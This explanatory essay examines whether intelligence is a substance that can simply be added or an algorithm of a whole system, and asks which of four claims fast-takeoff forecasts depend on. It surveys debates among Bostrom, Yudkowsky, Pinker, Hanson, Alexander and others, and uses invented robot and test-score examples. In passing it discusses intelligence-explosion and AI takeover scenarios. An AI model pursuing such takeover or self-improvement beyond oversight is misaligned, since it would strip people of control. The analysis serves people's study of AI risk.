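# Can Intelligence Simply Be Added to an Organism, or Is It an Algorithm of the Whole System?

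## The claim, the objection, and four things the claim can mean

A recurring dispute about artificial intelligence (AI) concerns what kind of thing intelligence is, and in particular whether anyone could add more of it to an animal or a machine, such as an octopus, a chimpanzee or a computer, without changing anything else. Gardeners do something similar when they use fertiliser to make a plant grow bigger while it stays the same species in the same pot.

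On the substance view, intelligence could simply be added to an organism, because it is like a substance that a system can have more of while the rest of it stays the same. The objection is the algorithm view, on which intelligence is a procedure that a whole physical system carries out, and so depends on how the system is organised. To make a watch more accurate, a watchmaker has to change the spring, the balance wheel or the way they fit together. On the algorithm view, making an octopus more intelligent would likewise require changing its parts or how they fit together.

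The dispute bears on forecasts of AI, because some forecasters expect machines to gain intelligence very quickly and critics have accused them of relying on the substance view. *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, a web page for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares intelligence on this view to a fluid that one can keep pumping out of the ground. The book warns of superhuman AI, but the page rejects the substance view too. It therefore helps to establish exactly what the view claims before asking whose forecasts depend on it.

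### Intelligence, algorithms and whole systems

The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter offer a working definition in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, where they write that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent here is anything that takes in information and acts on it. Their *Universal Intelligence* (2007) defends the wording with a survey of informal definitions from psychologists and AI researchers, about 70 according to *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011). The range of environments matters as much as the success. Hutter remarked in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) that Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, might be the best chess player on Earth, but it could do nothing else.

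The definition is about what a system achieves, whatever is inside it. Another page for the same book, *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, illustrates this with engines. A rocket engine, an electric motor and a hamster's muscles have almost nothing in common on the inside, but all of them turn some other form of energy into motion. The definition therefore does not favour either side, since either a substance or a procedure could in principle produce success at many goals.

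It does assume, as *Open Ended Intelligence* (2015) points out, that the agent is clearly distinct from its environment. The line between them is easy to draw for a robot in a factory but harder for a person with a notebook or a spider with a web, and where someone draws it determines whether a gain counts as the agent's own.

One rival definition, which Ord (2026) cites in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, comes from the AI researcher François Chollet. He defines intelligence as efficiency at learning new capabilities, measured as capability per unit of input, where the inputs include training data and computing power. If two systems have the same skills but one needed ten times the data to acquire them, Chollet would call that one less intelligent, whereas the two are equally intelligent on Legg and Hutter's definition.

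An algorithm is a finite set of exact steps that turns an input into an output. Long division is an example. Anyone who follows the steps gets the right answer, with a pencil or a computer, whether or not they understand why it works. Hutter's examples are games. Noughts and crosses has a best procedure, and a machine that follows it never loses. In principle, chess has one too, which is to search every possible continuation to the end of the game and pick the move with the best guaranteed result. No existing computer could finish that search, so real chess programs follow procedures that stop early. How well a program plays therefore depends on both the procedure and the machine that runs it. On Hutter's account, extra computing power helps only if the procedure uses it well.

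None of that is a problem for the substance view. People copy algorithms from one machine to another all the time, and a copied program looks much like a dose of a substance. The objection also needs the idea of a system-level property, which a whole has because of how its parts work together and which no part has by itself.

The blog post *Superbrains will not come out of a test tube* (2016) illustrates this with the speed of a car. A novice designer asks engineers what makes a car fast. They start with the engine and the fuel mix, then add tyres, aerodynamics and weight, and soon have to admit that just about every component affects the speed. The post argues against a plan to raise human intelligence through genes, which came with an estimate that 10,000 genes contribute to IQ. It raises the question of how many of those genes have other jobs in the body that the plan would disturb.

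The car comparison has a limit, though. Speed is a property of the whole car, but a mechanic may double it in five minutes by clearing a blocked fuel line. A system-level property can respond strongly to a change in one part if that part was limiting the others. Calling intelligence a system-level property does not settle whether animals or AI systems have such a limiting part, which is an empirical question.

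### Fast takeoff and the intelligence explosion

A fast takeoff is a rise of AI from about human level to far above it within days to months, too quickly for society to adjust. Writers differ on how short the period must be. The *Superintelligence FAQ* limits a fast takeoff to days or weeks. It calls a takeoff moderate in a scenario where AI is still less intelligent than a smart adult in late 2065 and far smarter than Einstein in 2066.

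An intelligence explosion is one way a takeoff might happen. It is a feedback loop in which AI systems design better AI systems, which design better ones still. The British mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), and Vernor Vinge's essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* later quoted the passage. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so he argued that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, which would set off an "intelligence explosion" and leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would therefore be the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

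Good's argument doesn't specify how long one machine takes to design the next, or how much better the next one is. It also doesn't describe adding an amount of anything to a machine. Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to incorporate vast artificial neural circuitry, and he expected ultraintelligent machines to design its successors on principles he declined to guess. That is a series of redesigns, which is at least compatible with the algorithm view. However, the phrase about human intelligence being left behind seems to presuppose some scale on which one mind can be ahead of another.

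A current version of the claim comes from Chan, Winter and colleagues, who include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026). They define an intelligence explosion by its effect, as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. In the loop they describe, AI systems become better and faster at AI research, which in effect enlarges the research workforce, and the larger workforce then produces better AI systems. They weigh this against diminishing returns, limits on computing power and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and steps such as long training runs that take a fixed amount of time. They judged that the productivity gains from automated research had not yet reached the threshold an explosion requires, but that newer systems were probably getting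 close.

The term "takeoff" refers to how fast capability grows, whereas "explosion" refers to growth through a loop of self-improvement. The loop could run for decades if every generation of AI needed a new kind of chip factory. Capability can also jump without any loop. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, gave an example in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He cited the fast recent gains in machine Go, made without anything he would even remotely consider a self-improving AI. He preferred to ask about "capability gain" in general, with self-improvement as one input among others.

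### Four claims inside the substance view

Someone who talks of giving a system more intelligence may have any of these in mind:

- The single-quantity claim: one scale ranks all minds from less to more intelligent.
- The small-change claim: a physically small and simple change can make a system much more intelligent.
- The separability claim: a system's intelligence can rise while its body, senses and surroundings stay the same.
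- The portability claim: the same addition would work on any body or machine.

Fertiliser more or less satisfies the counterpart of all four claims. A gardener can weigh any two plants and say which is heavier, a handful of fertiliser is enough, the plant can stay in the same pot at the same window, and the same bag works for roses and tomatoes. That may be why the comparison makes it easy to move from one claim to another without noticing. In other cases, some of the claims can be true while others are false.

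Temperature is a single quantity but not a substance. Physicists can put a cup of tea, a lake and a star on one temperature scale. Chemists of the late eighteenth century thought heat was a fluid, which they called caloric, but their successors gave up the idea because temperature reflects how vigorously a thing's particles are moving. The same amount of heat also has different effects on different things. One kilojoule warms a kilogram of copper by about 2.6 °C and a kilogram of water by about 0.24 °C, and it does not warm melting ice at all, because the heat goes into the melting. So the single-quantity claim holds for temperature, but the portability claim fails. The same could be true of minds. On his blog The Technium, the writer Kevin Kelly challenges people who believe intelligence has a single dimension to put a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus, a gorilla and several other animals in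 the correct ascending order, and he says there is no scientific evidence of such an order. Even if someone found one, it would not follow that some one thing could be given to all these animals to move each of them up.

The small-change claim holds for a software update. Physically, an update may amount to different charges in some memory cells, and it can let a program finish in a second what used to take an hour. The same file does nothing useful on a machine with an incompatible processor or operating system, so portability fails here too. The Christian Science Monitor's *Building a better brain?* reported a case in living animals that looks similar. In 1999 it described how scientists had added a single gene to mouse embryos and improved some of the basic mental skills on which intelligence builds. Michael Shapiro, a law professor and bioethics expert, told the newspaper that one altered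 gene was unlikely to turn an average person into the next Einstein, though a measurable difference was possible in principle. This was an informed opinion rather than an experimental finding, but the result in mice does not contradict it.

The separability claim holds for chess, within that narrow field. Replacing a beginner's chess program with Stockfish, which plays better than any human, improves the machine's results enormously, while the board, the rules, the opponent and the computer stay the same. The change is large, however, since the two programs share almost no code. The case also doesn't support the single-quantity claim. The machine now beats every human at chess but is as helpless as before at everything else, so it has no obvious place on a line between the parrot and the gorilla.

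A bright lamp in a dark warehouse illustrates portability. It helps every robot there that steers by camera, whatever its make or program, so the same addition works across many machines, though not on one without a camera. Separability fails, because nobody has changed the robots and the whole gain comes through their surroundings. It may seem wrong to call this a gain in intelligence at all. Hutter has a harder version, in which an agent gets instant access to all information. Its decisions will usually improve, and he allows that one might view that as an increase in intelligence. Whether the increase is in the agent or in the world around it depends on where one draws the boundary, which is the weak point that *Open Ended Intelligence* found in the definition.

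These cases do not test all twelve possible implications between the four claims, but they show that no claim implies all of the other three. A critic who proves that animals cannot be ranked on a single scale has not settled whether a small change could make one of them much smarter. And a proponent who finds a gene that made a mouse smarter has no evidence yet that it would make an octopus any smarter.

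### An invented example: two bodies, two controllers

The difference between the substance view and the algorithm view is easier to test with numbers. The numbers and robots below are invented.

A household owns two robots. One has good hands and several cameras. The other is a floor cleaner with wheels, a brush and a bump sensor. An engineer has an old control program and a new one, and can install either in either robot. She tests each of the four combinations on 100 household jobs and counts how many it completes. Here are two possible sets of scores.

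| Pattern | Robot | Old controller | New controller | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gains add | With hands | 20 | 50 | 30 |
| Gains add | Floor cleaner | 10 | 40 | 30 |
| Body and controller interact | With hands | 20 | 80 | 60 |
| Body and controller interact | Floor cleaner | 10 | 15 | 5 |

If gains add, each score is a contribution from the body plus a contribution from the controller, and the new controller raises the score by 30 points whichever robot gets it. If body and controller interact, the new controller raises the score by 60 points in the robot with hands and by 5 in the floor cleaner. The size of the interaction is the difference between the two gains, which is 60 − 5 = 55 points here and 30 − 30 = 0 in the additive case. The average gain when they interact is 32.5 points, but that figure describes neither robot and can't be used to predict the gain in a third.

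The substance view, at least when it includes portability, predicts the additive pattern, because a dose of a substance should be the same wherever it is added. The algorithm view predicts the interacting pattern, because a procedure depends on the inputs it gets and the actions available to it. Even an excellent plan for emptying the dishwasher is useless to a machine without hands, and a controller that is very good at interpreting camera images can do little with the signal from a bump sensor.

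This example favors the algorithm view, since hardly anyone would expect a floor cleaner to complete 40 household jobs. With two similar bodies, such as two robots with slightly different grippers, the scores might be close to additive even if the algorithm view were correct. An additive result is therefore informative only when the bodies differ enough that an interaction could have appeared.

A defender of the substance view can also reply that the new controller may have increased both robots' intelligence equally, but the floor cleaner lacks the means to express the gain, much as a paralysed physicist is still a physicist. This reply has some force, but it slightly changes the definition of intelligence. Under the working definition, intelligence is success at goals, so the cleaner gained only 5 points. To claim that it gained another 55 it cannot express, the defender has to define intelligence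 as a capacity that a system would show in some better body, and then specify that body. Much of the disagreement over separability is about whether it is reasonable to define intelligence this way.

The gap between the two gains also depends on how the jobs are scored. Ord points out that progress in computer chess has been roughly linear in Elo ratings, the usual scale for chess players, but exponential in the odds of beating a player of fixed strength. Another way of scoring household jobs could likewise shrink the gap or even remove it. Still, the scores are counts of finished jobs, so 60 jobs against 5 is a real difference for the household. Some interactions would also remain under any change of scale that preserves the order of the scores. The clearest case is a reversal, in which the new controller does better than the old one in one robot and worse in the other.

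### Which of the claims a takeoff might need

If the interacting pattern is the usual one in robots and animals, it is not obvious how much of a problem that would be for a fast takeoff. A takeoff would happen in AI systems, on computers that engineers had built or adapted for them, so it might not matter whether the same improvements would also work in an octopus. It might matter a good deal whether an improvement that works in one AI model still works in its successor, which would be a much more modest kind of portability.

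A takeoff may not have to start with systems that are individually more intelligent. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two ways AI progress can feed back into itself. Capability is the share of AI research tasks that AI can perform. Efficiency is the research output per unit of computing power on the tasks already automated, so greater efficiency amounts to more of the same artificial researchers on the same computers. Ord thinks that a model in which only efficiency grows is really a model of an "efficiency explosion", and that it gives something like a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on raising their intelligence. But according to the paper, the tasks that AI cannot yet do eventually limit progress from efficiency alone.

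A fast takeoff may therefore need only some of the four claims. Perhaps it needs a version of the small-change claim, so that each improvement comes quickly, or a version of separability, so that software can improve while the hardware stays the same. It might not need a scale that ranks parrots and gorillas, although "far above human level" must mean above on some measure.

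## How critics and proponents of fast takeoff have described intelligence

Most of the vivid descriptions of intelligence as a substance come from people who reject that view. Critics of fast takeoff have likened it to a potion, an elixir and a philosopher's stone. Two proponents compared it to a fluid pumped out of the ground, but they were summarising an accusation against their own side. These descriptions do not show that anyone holds the view. Establishing that requires looking at what each side asserts and which of the four claims each assertion concerns.

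### An elixir or a set of gadgets

In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, a chapter of the 2019 collection *Possible Minds*, the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker objects to stories that treat intelligence as a "wish-granting potion that agents possess in different amounts". In these stories, humans have more of it than animals and a machine will have more than humans, so the machine will domesticate or exterminate humans as humans did animals. This objection targets the single-quantity claim. Pinker also objects to treating intelligence as a "miraculous elixir" that can solve any problem, an idea that none of the four claims covers. Even the portability claim is different, since someone could believe in an elixir that solves every problem but works only in human brains.

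Pinker instead describes intelligence as a collection of gadgets, software modules that each hold knowledge of how to pursue certain goals in a certain domain. People have modules for finding food, winning friends and bringing up children, and a computer may have some for recognising faces or sorting accounts. A system has to acquire this knowledge one domain at a time, by engaging with the world at the speed events happen. This is a version of the algorithm view, with many algorithms instead of one.

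Pinker returned to the subject in an exchange with Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing researcher who was about to spend a year at OpenAI working on AI safety. Aaronson (2022) published it as *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*. Pinker wanted a definition "in terms of mechanism rather than magic", and proposed the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment. A basketball strategy can be smart under professional rules and stupid under college rules, so in his view there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments. Legg and Hutter use a very similar definition but add up an agent's performance over all environments. Pinker's inference has a gap, because nothing in his definition stops one agent from beating another in most environments. For example, a coach who reads the rule book before choosing a strategy will do well under both sets of rules.

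Aaronson admitted that he had no principled definition of general intelligence and instead gave the example of an AI that says whatever Albert Einstein would have said, but thinks a thousand times faster. As a last resort, it could do this by simulating his brain neuron by neuron. Given the physics of 1904, it would discover special relativity in a few hours and general relativity a few days later. These times are roughly right, since Einstein needed about one year and about eleven years, and a thousandth of those is nine hours and four days.

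The example makes Einstein run a thousand times faster but leaves him, his procedure and his simulated study otherwise unchanged. This is somewhat like increasing a dose, and it does not require a scale that ranks all minds. If the added speed counts as more intelligence, the example is a case of the separability claim.

Pinker doubted that it should count, since a faster Einstein would still be bad at whatever Einstein was bad at, which in Pinker's opinion included world politics. He added that a fixed speed-up helps little when the number of possibilities grows exponentially. If every extra assumption in a theory doubles the number of candidate theories, a thousandfold speed-up lets a scientist search theories with only about ten more assumptions, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Scientific progress depends on knowing where to look, which is a matter of how the search works. Aaronson answered that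 his example already included Einstein's talent for knowing where to look. That seems right, but it doesn't address Pinker's other point, that particle accelerators and clinical trials would still take as long as they do now, so scientists who think a thousand times faster would not make science a thousand times faster.

In 2022, Pinker wrote that nobody was using GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of the time, to answer email or draft a legal brief, except to show that it could imitate one. People now use its successors for both, and the same model does both jobs. This counts against the expectation of a separate gadget for every task, though his demand for a mechanism still stands.

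Other researchers share his doubts about generality. In the 2017 essay to which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published Yudkowsky's reply, François Chollet denied that general intelligence exists. The psychologist Alison Gopnik said much the same in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*. In December 2025, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS*, the AI researcher Yann LeCun repeated the denial on a podcast, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called him "just plain incorrect". Hassabis could be right even if intelligence is not a single quantity, because a mind may be able to handle many kinds of problem even if no single number measures its intelligence.

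### Whether the forecasts rest on one number

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that a machine with human-level intelligence would probably lead fairly soon to one far above it. In a review of the book, *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014), the computer scientist Ernest Davis objected that Bostrom treats intelligence as a potentially infinite quantity with a single, well-defined value, and even writes differential equations for it. Davis anticipated the defence that this was only a simplification, and replied that Bostrom's argument depends on it. Without it, he argued, there is much less reason to expect machines to move quickly from human to superhuman intelligence.

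He did not deny that some things about a mind, such as processing speed, brain size and memory, come in amounts. But he wrote that nobody knows how these relate to intelligence across animals, because nobody has a useful way to measure it. He therefore rejected a view he attributed to Bostrom, that someone with a human-level machine could get a superintelligence "just by making the thing faster and bigger". This view combines the separability claim with half of the small-change claim, since the change is simple but may be physically enormous.

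Davis made two arguments against it. First, a machine can do anything that a machine ten times as fast can do, if its owner waits ten times as long. Second, a larger brain does not necessarily bring power. Bostrom expected a superintelligence to compare to humans as humans compare to mice, and Davis asked what would follow if the comparison were more like an elephant to a mouse. The blog New Savanna (2022), which likens superintelligence to the alchemists' philosopher's stone, reports a similar remark by Ted Underwood that the parts of thinking that clearly scale are speed, parallel processing and memory, and that laptops already have superhuman amounts of all three without being masterminds.

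MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, published in February 2015, defends Bostrom mainly by quoting him. One of Bostrom's growth curves reaches infinity after 18 months, but he noted that the assumption behind it would fail as a system approached the physical limits of information processing, if not before. He described the equations as "intended for illustration only", and wrote that one could instead represent a mind's abilities as a surface in a space of many dimensions. He also wrote that if we learned that some future AI had an IQ of 6,455, we would have no idea what it could do, and that it might be a bundle of special-purpose programs for solving IQ tests. These remarks suggest that he probably did not seriously believe intelligence is a single quantity.

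Bostrom's caveats do not settle whether his argument works without a single number for intelligence. To show that it could, MIRI used a version by the philosopher David Chalmers. In this version, people may be able to create systems that are better at programming than they are, and those systems may create better programmers in turn. If programming ability also tends to rise together with various reasoning abilities, then those abilities will grow explosively as well. This version compares systems only on programming ability, but it depends on the correlation, and MIRI listed as an open question whether the other abilities would keep up or lag far behind. So Davis was right that dropping the single number leaves a gap in the argument. A correlation between abilities could fill it, but whether AI systems have that correlation is an empirical question that nobody could have settled in 2015.

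The two sides are closer on speed than they sound. MIRI replied that saving time is exactly the ability to worry about. At a million times human speed, an artificial scientist would do about 115 years of thinking in an hour and 2,700 years in a day. But MIRI conceded that a discovery that needs a huge particle accelerator would have to wait for the accelerator. Pinker later raised the same reservation about the fast Einstein. The two sides still disagree about how many important problems have to wait for something other than thought.

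In humans, the general factor, g, might look like an amount of intelligence. Psychologists use it to summarise the tendency of people who do well on one mental test to do well on others. Pinker accepts that g is real and useful, so the writer Sarah Constantin asked why it could not be extrapolated beyond the human range. Aaronson posted Pinker's answer in *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!* Pinker compares g to an athlete's overall score in the pentathlon. Better swimmers may be better fencers on average, but he argues that this explains nothing about how bodies work and that extrapolating it to a super-athlete is fantasy. He added that if high IQ scores were enough, superintelligence would have existed since the 1970s, because a few lines of code could already recall strings of digits far better than any human.

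This is close to Bostrom's remark about the IQ of 6,455. A leading critic and a leading proponent agree that we could learn little about a superhuman machine from its IQ, the one number psychologists have for intelligence. The writer Richard Hanania suggested to Pinker that public arguments about g may have primed people to imagine a linear scale of intelligence that runs across species and on to machines. His suggestion is a guess, but it would explain how this picture could be common in conversation and rare in print.

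### Betterness, strength and horsepower

The economist Robin Hanson made a different complaint, that the word "intelligence" explains very little. He had debated fast takeoff at length with Yudkowsky in 2008, in exchanges later collected as a book. In *The Betterness Explosion*, a 2011 post on the blog Overcoming Bias, he imagines that someone discovers a general theory of betterness and uses it to become healthier, richer and better organised, and also to make the theory better. After a few rounds, this person could take over the world.

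The story is silly because betterness mostly concerns what people want, and there is little reason to expect a powerful theory of it. Hanson thinks stories of an intelligence explosion use "intelligence" in nearly the same sense. A machine or company is called intelligent when it has many useful capabilities, so making it broadly smarter means improving many of them, which usually can't be done quickly. This is an argument against the small-change claim, but it doesn't settle whether minds can be ranked, since something better in many different ways might still be better overall.

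Hanson allows an exception only for artificial restrictions. If someone is so heavily drugged that they can hardly think, removing the drug will improve many of their abilities at once, just as clearing a blocked fuel line would improve many aspects of a car's performance. But he does not show that brains and AI programs have no other kinds of restrictions.

*The Futility of Intelligence* applies a similar test to particular sentences, such as the prediction that a friendly AI will use its superhuman intelligence to work out what humanity collectively wants. Deleting the words about intelligence leaves the predicted result unchanged and the method no vaguer. The paper suggests writing "powerful algorithm" instead and then describing the procedure in detail, which at least makes it obvious when there are no details to give.

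Readers of Overcoming Bias made two good objections to Hanson. One argued that a better cup of tea and a better car have no mechanism in common, whereas many kinds of intelligent behaviour might depend on a shared mechanism that someone could improve. Another doubted that anyone needs a theory to improve intelligence. Once a brain-like pattern runs as software, this commenter argued, an engineer can add a batch of neurons, test whether the program gets through mazes better, and keep the change if it does. Both objections offer possibilities rather than evidence, but they clarify what the disagreement is about, because "intelligence" is like "betterness" only if the abilities it covers have no important causes in common.

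Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that different mental abilities do have common causes. His post *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023) replies to the charge that arguments for an intelligence explosion require Platonism, which here means the belief that intelligence exists as a pure essence, apart from any particular ability. Alexander answers that intelligence only has to exist in the way that strength does. Saying that the boxer Mike Tyson is stronger than Alexander's grandmother is shorthand for saying that he would beat her at lifting weights, wrestling, grip strength and so on, and it doesn't require an essence of strength. Whether Tyson is stronger than Arnold Schwarzenegger may have no answer, since one might punch better while the other lifts more.

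The shorthand is useful as long as the separate abilities are correlated. Alexander cites a correlation of 0.72 between verbal and mathematical scores on the SAT, the American university entrance test, and 0.76 between the grip strength of a person's two hands. The SAT figure means that roughly half of the variation in one score is associated with variation in the other (0.72² ≈ 0.52). For people, that is a good case for a loose version of the single-quantity claim, in which only some pairs of people can be clearly ranked.

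His extension to animals and machines is weaker. He observes that humans beat chimpanzees, cows and fish on both halves of the test, and that GPT-4 beats GPT-2 on both. A fish would score nothing on either half, so the test can't show much about whether a fish's own abilities are correlated. A pocket calculator is an exception to the rule he proposes for "people, animals, or artifacts", because it does arithmetic better than anyone but cannot read. The comparison between language models is more relevant, though GPT-2 and GPT-4 belong to the same family and have similar designs.

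Alexander uses a comparison with cars to describe the history of AI research. For years, he writes, fashionable researchers accused their rivals of believing that intelligence was a mystical substance, like someone who thinks a car is made of horsepower and crams enough of it under the bonnet without worrying about pistons or spark plugs. Then OpenAI tried what he calls the "giant blob of intelligence" strategy, and it worked. He connects this with computer scientist Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson" that adding computing power and training data works better than building human understanding into a program by hand.

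Pinker had also used the horsepower analogy a year earlier, for nearly the opposite purpose. He wrote that g is like horsepower, a meaningful variable that does not explain how a car moves. The two uses are compatible, because horsepower can rank engines even though increasing it requires a bigger or better engine. In Alexander's own account, the blob similarly corresponds to the engine rather than the horsepower, despite its name. It is a neural network "arranged in a mildly clever way" that does better when it is bigger, is arranged more cleverly or has more data.

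To show that the idea of an intelligence explosion is coherent, Alexander imagines a box of steroids with a tight lid. Anyone strong enough to open the box can take the steroids and become stronger. In his second contribution to the exchange with Aaronson, Pinker says that steroids increase strength and speed but that nobody can scale them up to produce the powers of Superman. Both can be right, because one box gives one round of improvement, and an explosion would need a long series of boxes whose contents kept working. Alexander says that the idea's coherence does not show an explosion will happen.

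### Whether any proponent holds the full substance view

Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares come closest to answering the question directly. On their page for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they reject the fluid picture and grant that more hardware will sometimes, but not always, produce a smarter AI, and that greater intelligence may not always bring greater power. They cite Davis as an example of the accusation, but his review doesn't mention a fluid, and the image seems to be their own paraphrase of his objection.

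Their denial is consistent with Yudkowsky's earlier work. His *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) treats the central question as one about returns on investment, in which more computing power, faster computers or improved cognitive algorithms lead to mental work that produces "larger brains, faster brains, or better mind designs". Of these three results, only better design is not a matter of amount. Hanson later described the proponents' scenario in similar terms. In a passage from *The Age of Em*, quoted in Muehlhauser's *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (2016), a small team finds a big innovation in AI software architecture and applies it to its own system. A new architecture changes how the system is organised, so even this critic's version of the scenario fits the algorithm view.

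Proponents make some of the four claims, but usually with conditions. The blog post *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, which defends taking AI risk seriously, says that a great deal of processing power will not by itself make a system intelligent, but might make a reasonably general system superintelligent. This limits the separability claim to machines that already have the right organisation. Alexander's recipe is simple but physically vast, so it meets only half of the small-change claim, and its training data must come from outside the system. Aaronson imagines an Einstein who is faster but otherwise unchanged.

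Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Soares, Aaronson and Alexander do not assert the portability claim. In its purest form, the claim would be that intelligence could be sprayed onto any body, like paint, and work equally well on an octopus and a floor cleaner. The full substance view, which combines all four claims, therefore looks like a view that opponents attribute to proponents rather than one that proponents have argued for. In *Taking Superintelligence Seriously*, the policy researcher Miles Brundage complained at the time that mischaracterisations of Bostrom's ideas were everywhere.

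The attribution has some basis, however. Yudkowsky and Soares deny that intelligence is a simple scalar quantity, but immediately add that there are levels AI hasn't reached. Bostrom wrote an equation with one symbol for intelligence, regardless of how he later described it. Alexander writes that chimps are smarter than cows and Einstein is smarter than his readers, as if each were further along the same line. Kevin Kelly, in The Technium, compares this way of speaking to measuring sound in decibels, where it is easy to imagine the level rising forever. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* also finds the assumption of a rough single ranking common in discussions of AI progress.

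One mind can be called a level above another if it does at least as well at every task and better at some. This definition needs no total score, but it doesn't place humans above chimpanzees, which is the comparison proponents care about most. As Alexander himself notes, humans are not smarter than chimpanzees in every way. Ranking humans higher anyway requires deciding which tasks count and how much, and that produces a single total score. MIRI counts the ability to solve practical problems and shape the future, and *There are no free lunches* counts the skills needed to predict and influence the world. These choices are sensible for someone worried about a takeover, since chimpanzees' advantages have not helped them much against people.

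## Whether intelligence is a single quantity

Intelligence is a single quantity only if different sensible ways of averaging scores across tasks rank minds in roughly the same order. Being able to compute an average is not enough, because any set of scores has one, and the ranking could depend on the choice of average rather than on the minds. How far the rankings agree depends mainly on how strongly the abilities correlate, which researchers have measured much better in people and AI systems than across animal species.

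### Tasks and weights

Kevin Kelly's challenge to rank animals by intelligence comes from *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published on The Technium. He compares the single scale of intelligence to the mistaken picture of evolution as a ladder, with fish on a low rung, then reptiles, then mammals, and humans at the top. Every living species has had equally long to evolve, so Kelly prefers a circle with all of them on the rim. He thinks a ladder of minds is just as mythical, because each species has its own strengths and weaknesses. He writes that a squirrel can remember the exact locations of several thousand acorns for years, which is far beyond any human's ability.

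Kelly's comparison with evolution proves less than he thinks, because cheetahs and tortoises have also had equally long to evolve, and cheetahs are still faster. His better argument is that zoologists have many measures of particular animal abilities but none that combines them. He concedes that animals might have a general intelligence that nobody can measure yet, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept.

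The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that better measurement would not produce a single correct score for intelligence. Suppose someone lists every type of cognitive task, scores a system on each, and combines the scores into a weighted total. One such model might give the system an intelligence of 3.56, but there will always be another that is about as plausible and gives a very different result. Recognising objects in a cluttered room, for example, takes extremely complex processing, so leaving it out would ignore a large part of what most people's minds do. Including it means deciding how much it counts against, say, solving word puzzles, and nothing about the two abilities determines the right weighting.

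An example shows when the weights matter. Suppose three minds take tests of route-finding, word puzzles and memory, each marked out of 100. Model X gives route-finding 60% of the weight and the other two tests 20% each. Model Y gives word puzzles 60% and the other two 20% each.

| Mind | Route-finding | Word puzzles | Memory | Total, Model X | Total, Model Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 20 | 50 | 62 | 38 |
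| B | 30 | 70 | 60 | 44 | 60 |
| C | 90 | 80 | 70 | 84 | 80 |

A ranks above B under Model X and below B under Model Y, so nobody can say which is more intelligent without first choosing between the models. C ranks first under both. It beats A by 10, 60 and 20 points and B by 60, 10 and 10, so its weighted average is higher than theirs whatever the weights are, as long as none is negative. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument therefore counts against ranking A and B against each other, but not against ranking C above both.

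How common minds like C are depends on how strongly abilities are correlated. If abilities were unrelated, the chance that one of two minds would beat the other on every task would be 1 in 4 with three tasks, 1 in 512 with ten and about 1 in 524,000 with twenty. If abilities were perfectly correlated, one mind would always beat the other on every task.

The weights also matter less when abilities are correlated. Suppose a large group of minds takes the three tests above, with scores equally spread out on each. If the three abilities are unrelated, the totals from Model X and Model Y correlate at 0.64. If each pair of abilities correlates at 0.72, which is Scott Alexander's figure for verbal and mathematical SAT scores, the two totals correlate at 0.95. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept the principle, writing that a linear scale sacrifices a huge amount of information to the extent that the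 correlations are weak. They believe the correlations are weak across species and to some extent within them, but the test results suggest that they are not weak among people.

### The general factor in people

The psychologist Charles Spearman reported the correlations between test scores behind the general factor, g, in 1904, and later researchers have found them in many populations. One way to calculate g is to find the first principal component, which is the weighted total of the test scores that captures the most variance, or differences between people. According to Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, this component typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance, which leaves about half of the differences unexplained.

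Krakauer also cites a finding relevant to Model X and Model Y. The general factors from test batteries that different people had designed to measure different abilities correlated at more than 0.95. So when humans take mental tests, the choice of battery hardly changes how people rank. However, the batteries leave out many of the abilities that Chilson and Schwitzgebel have in mind, such as grasping objects with five fingers.

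Ranking people by intelligence is still imprecise when they are close in ability. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander mentions that Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, scored 135 on an IQ test. That puts him in about the top 1% of people, even though he became famous only for chess, so chess skill and the abilities IQ tests measure clearly go together. But some university professors would probably score higher than he did, and he would easily beat them at chess.

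None of this shows what causes the correlations. Krakauer distinguishes g as a statistical pattern from g as a single thing in the mind that produces the pattern. Spearman believed in the second and called it "mental energy", which makes intelligence resemble a substance. In 1916, Godfrey Thomson suggested that test scores could correlate without such a thing, because different tests may draw on overlapping sets of small processes.

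To check Thomson's idea with invented numbers, suppose a mind has 100 small skills, all equally important and unrelated, and each test draws on 72 of them at random. Two tests will then share about 52 skills, and scores on them will correlate at about 52/72, or 0.72. That matches the SAT figure, although this mind contains nothing that corresponds to g. Another explanation, called mutualism, is that abilities help one another develop. For example, a child who reads more learns more words, and knowing more words makes reading easier.

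A correlation found in people may not hold in machines, so whether AI systems have their own general factor is a separate question. Researchers have looked for one by treating models as test-takers and benchmarks as tests.

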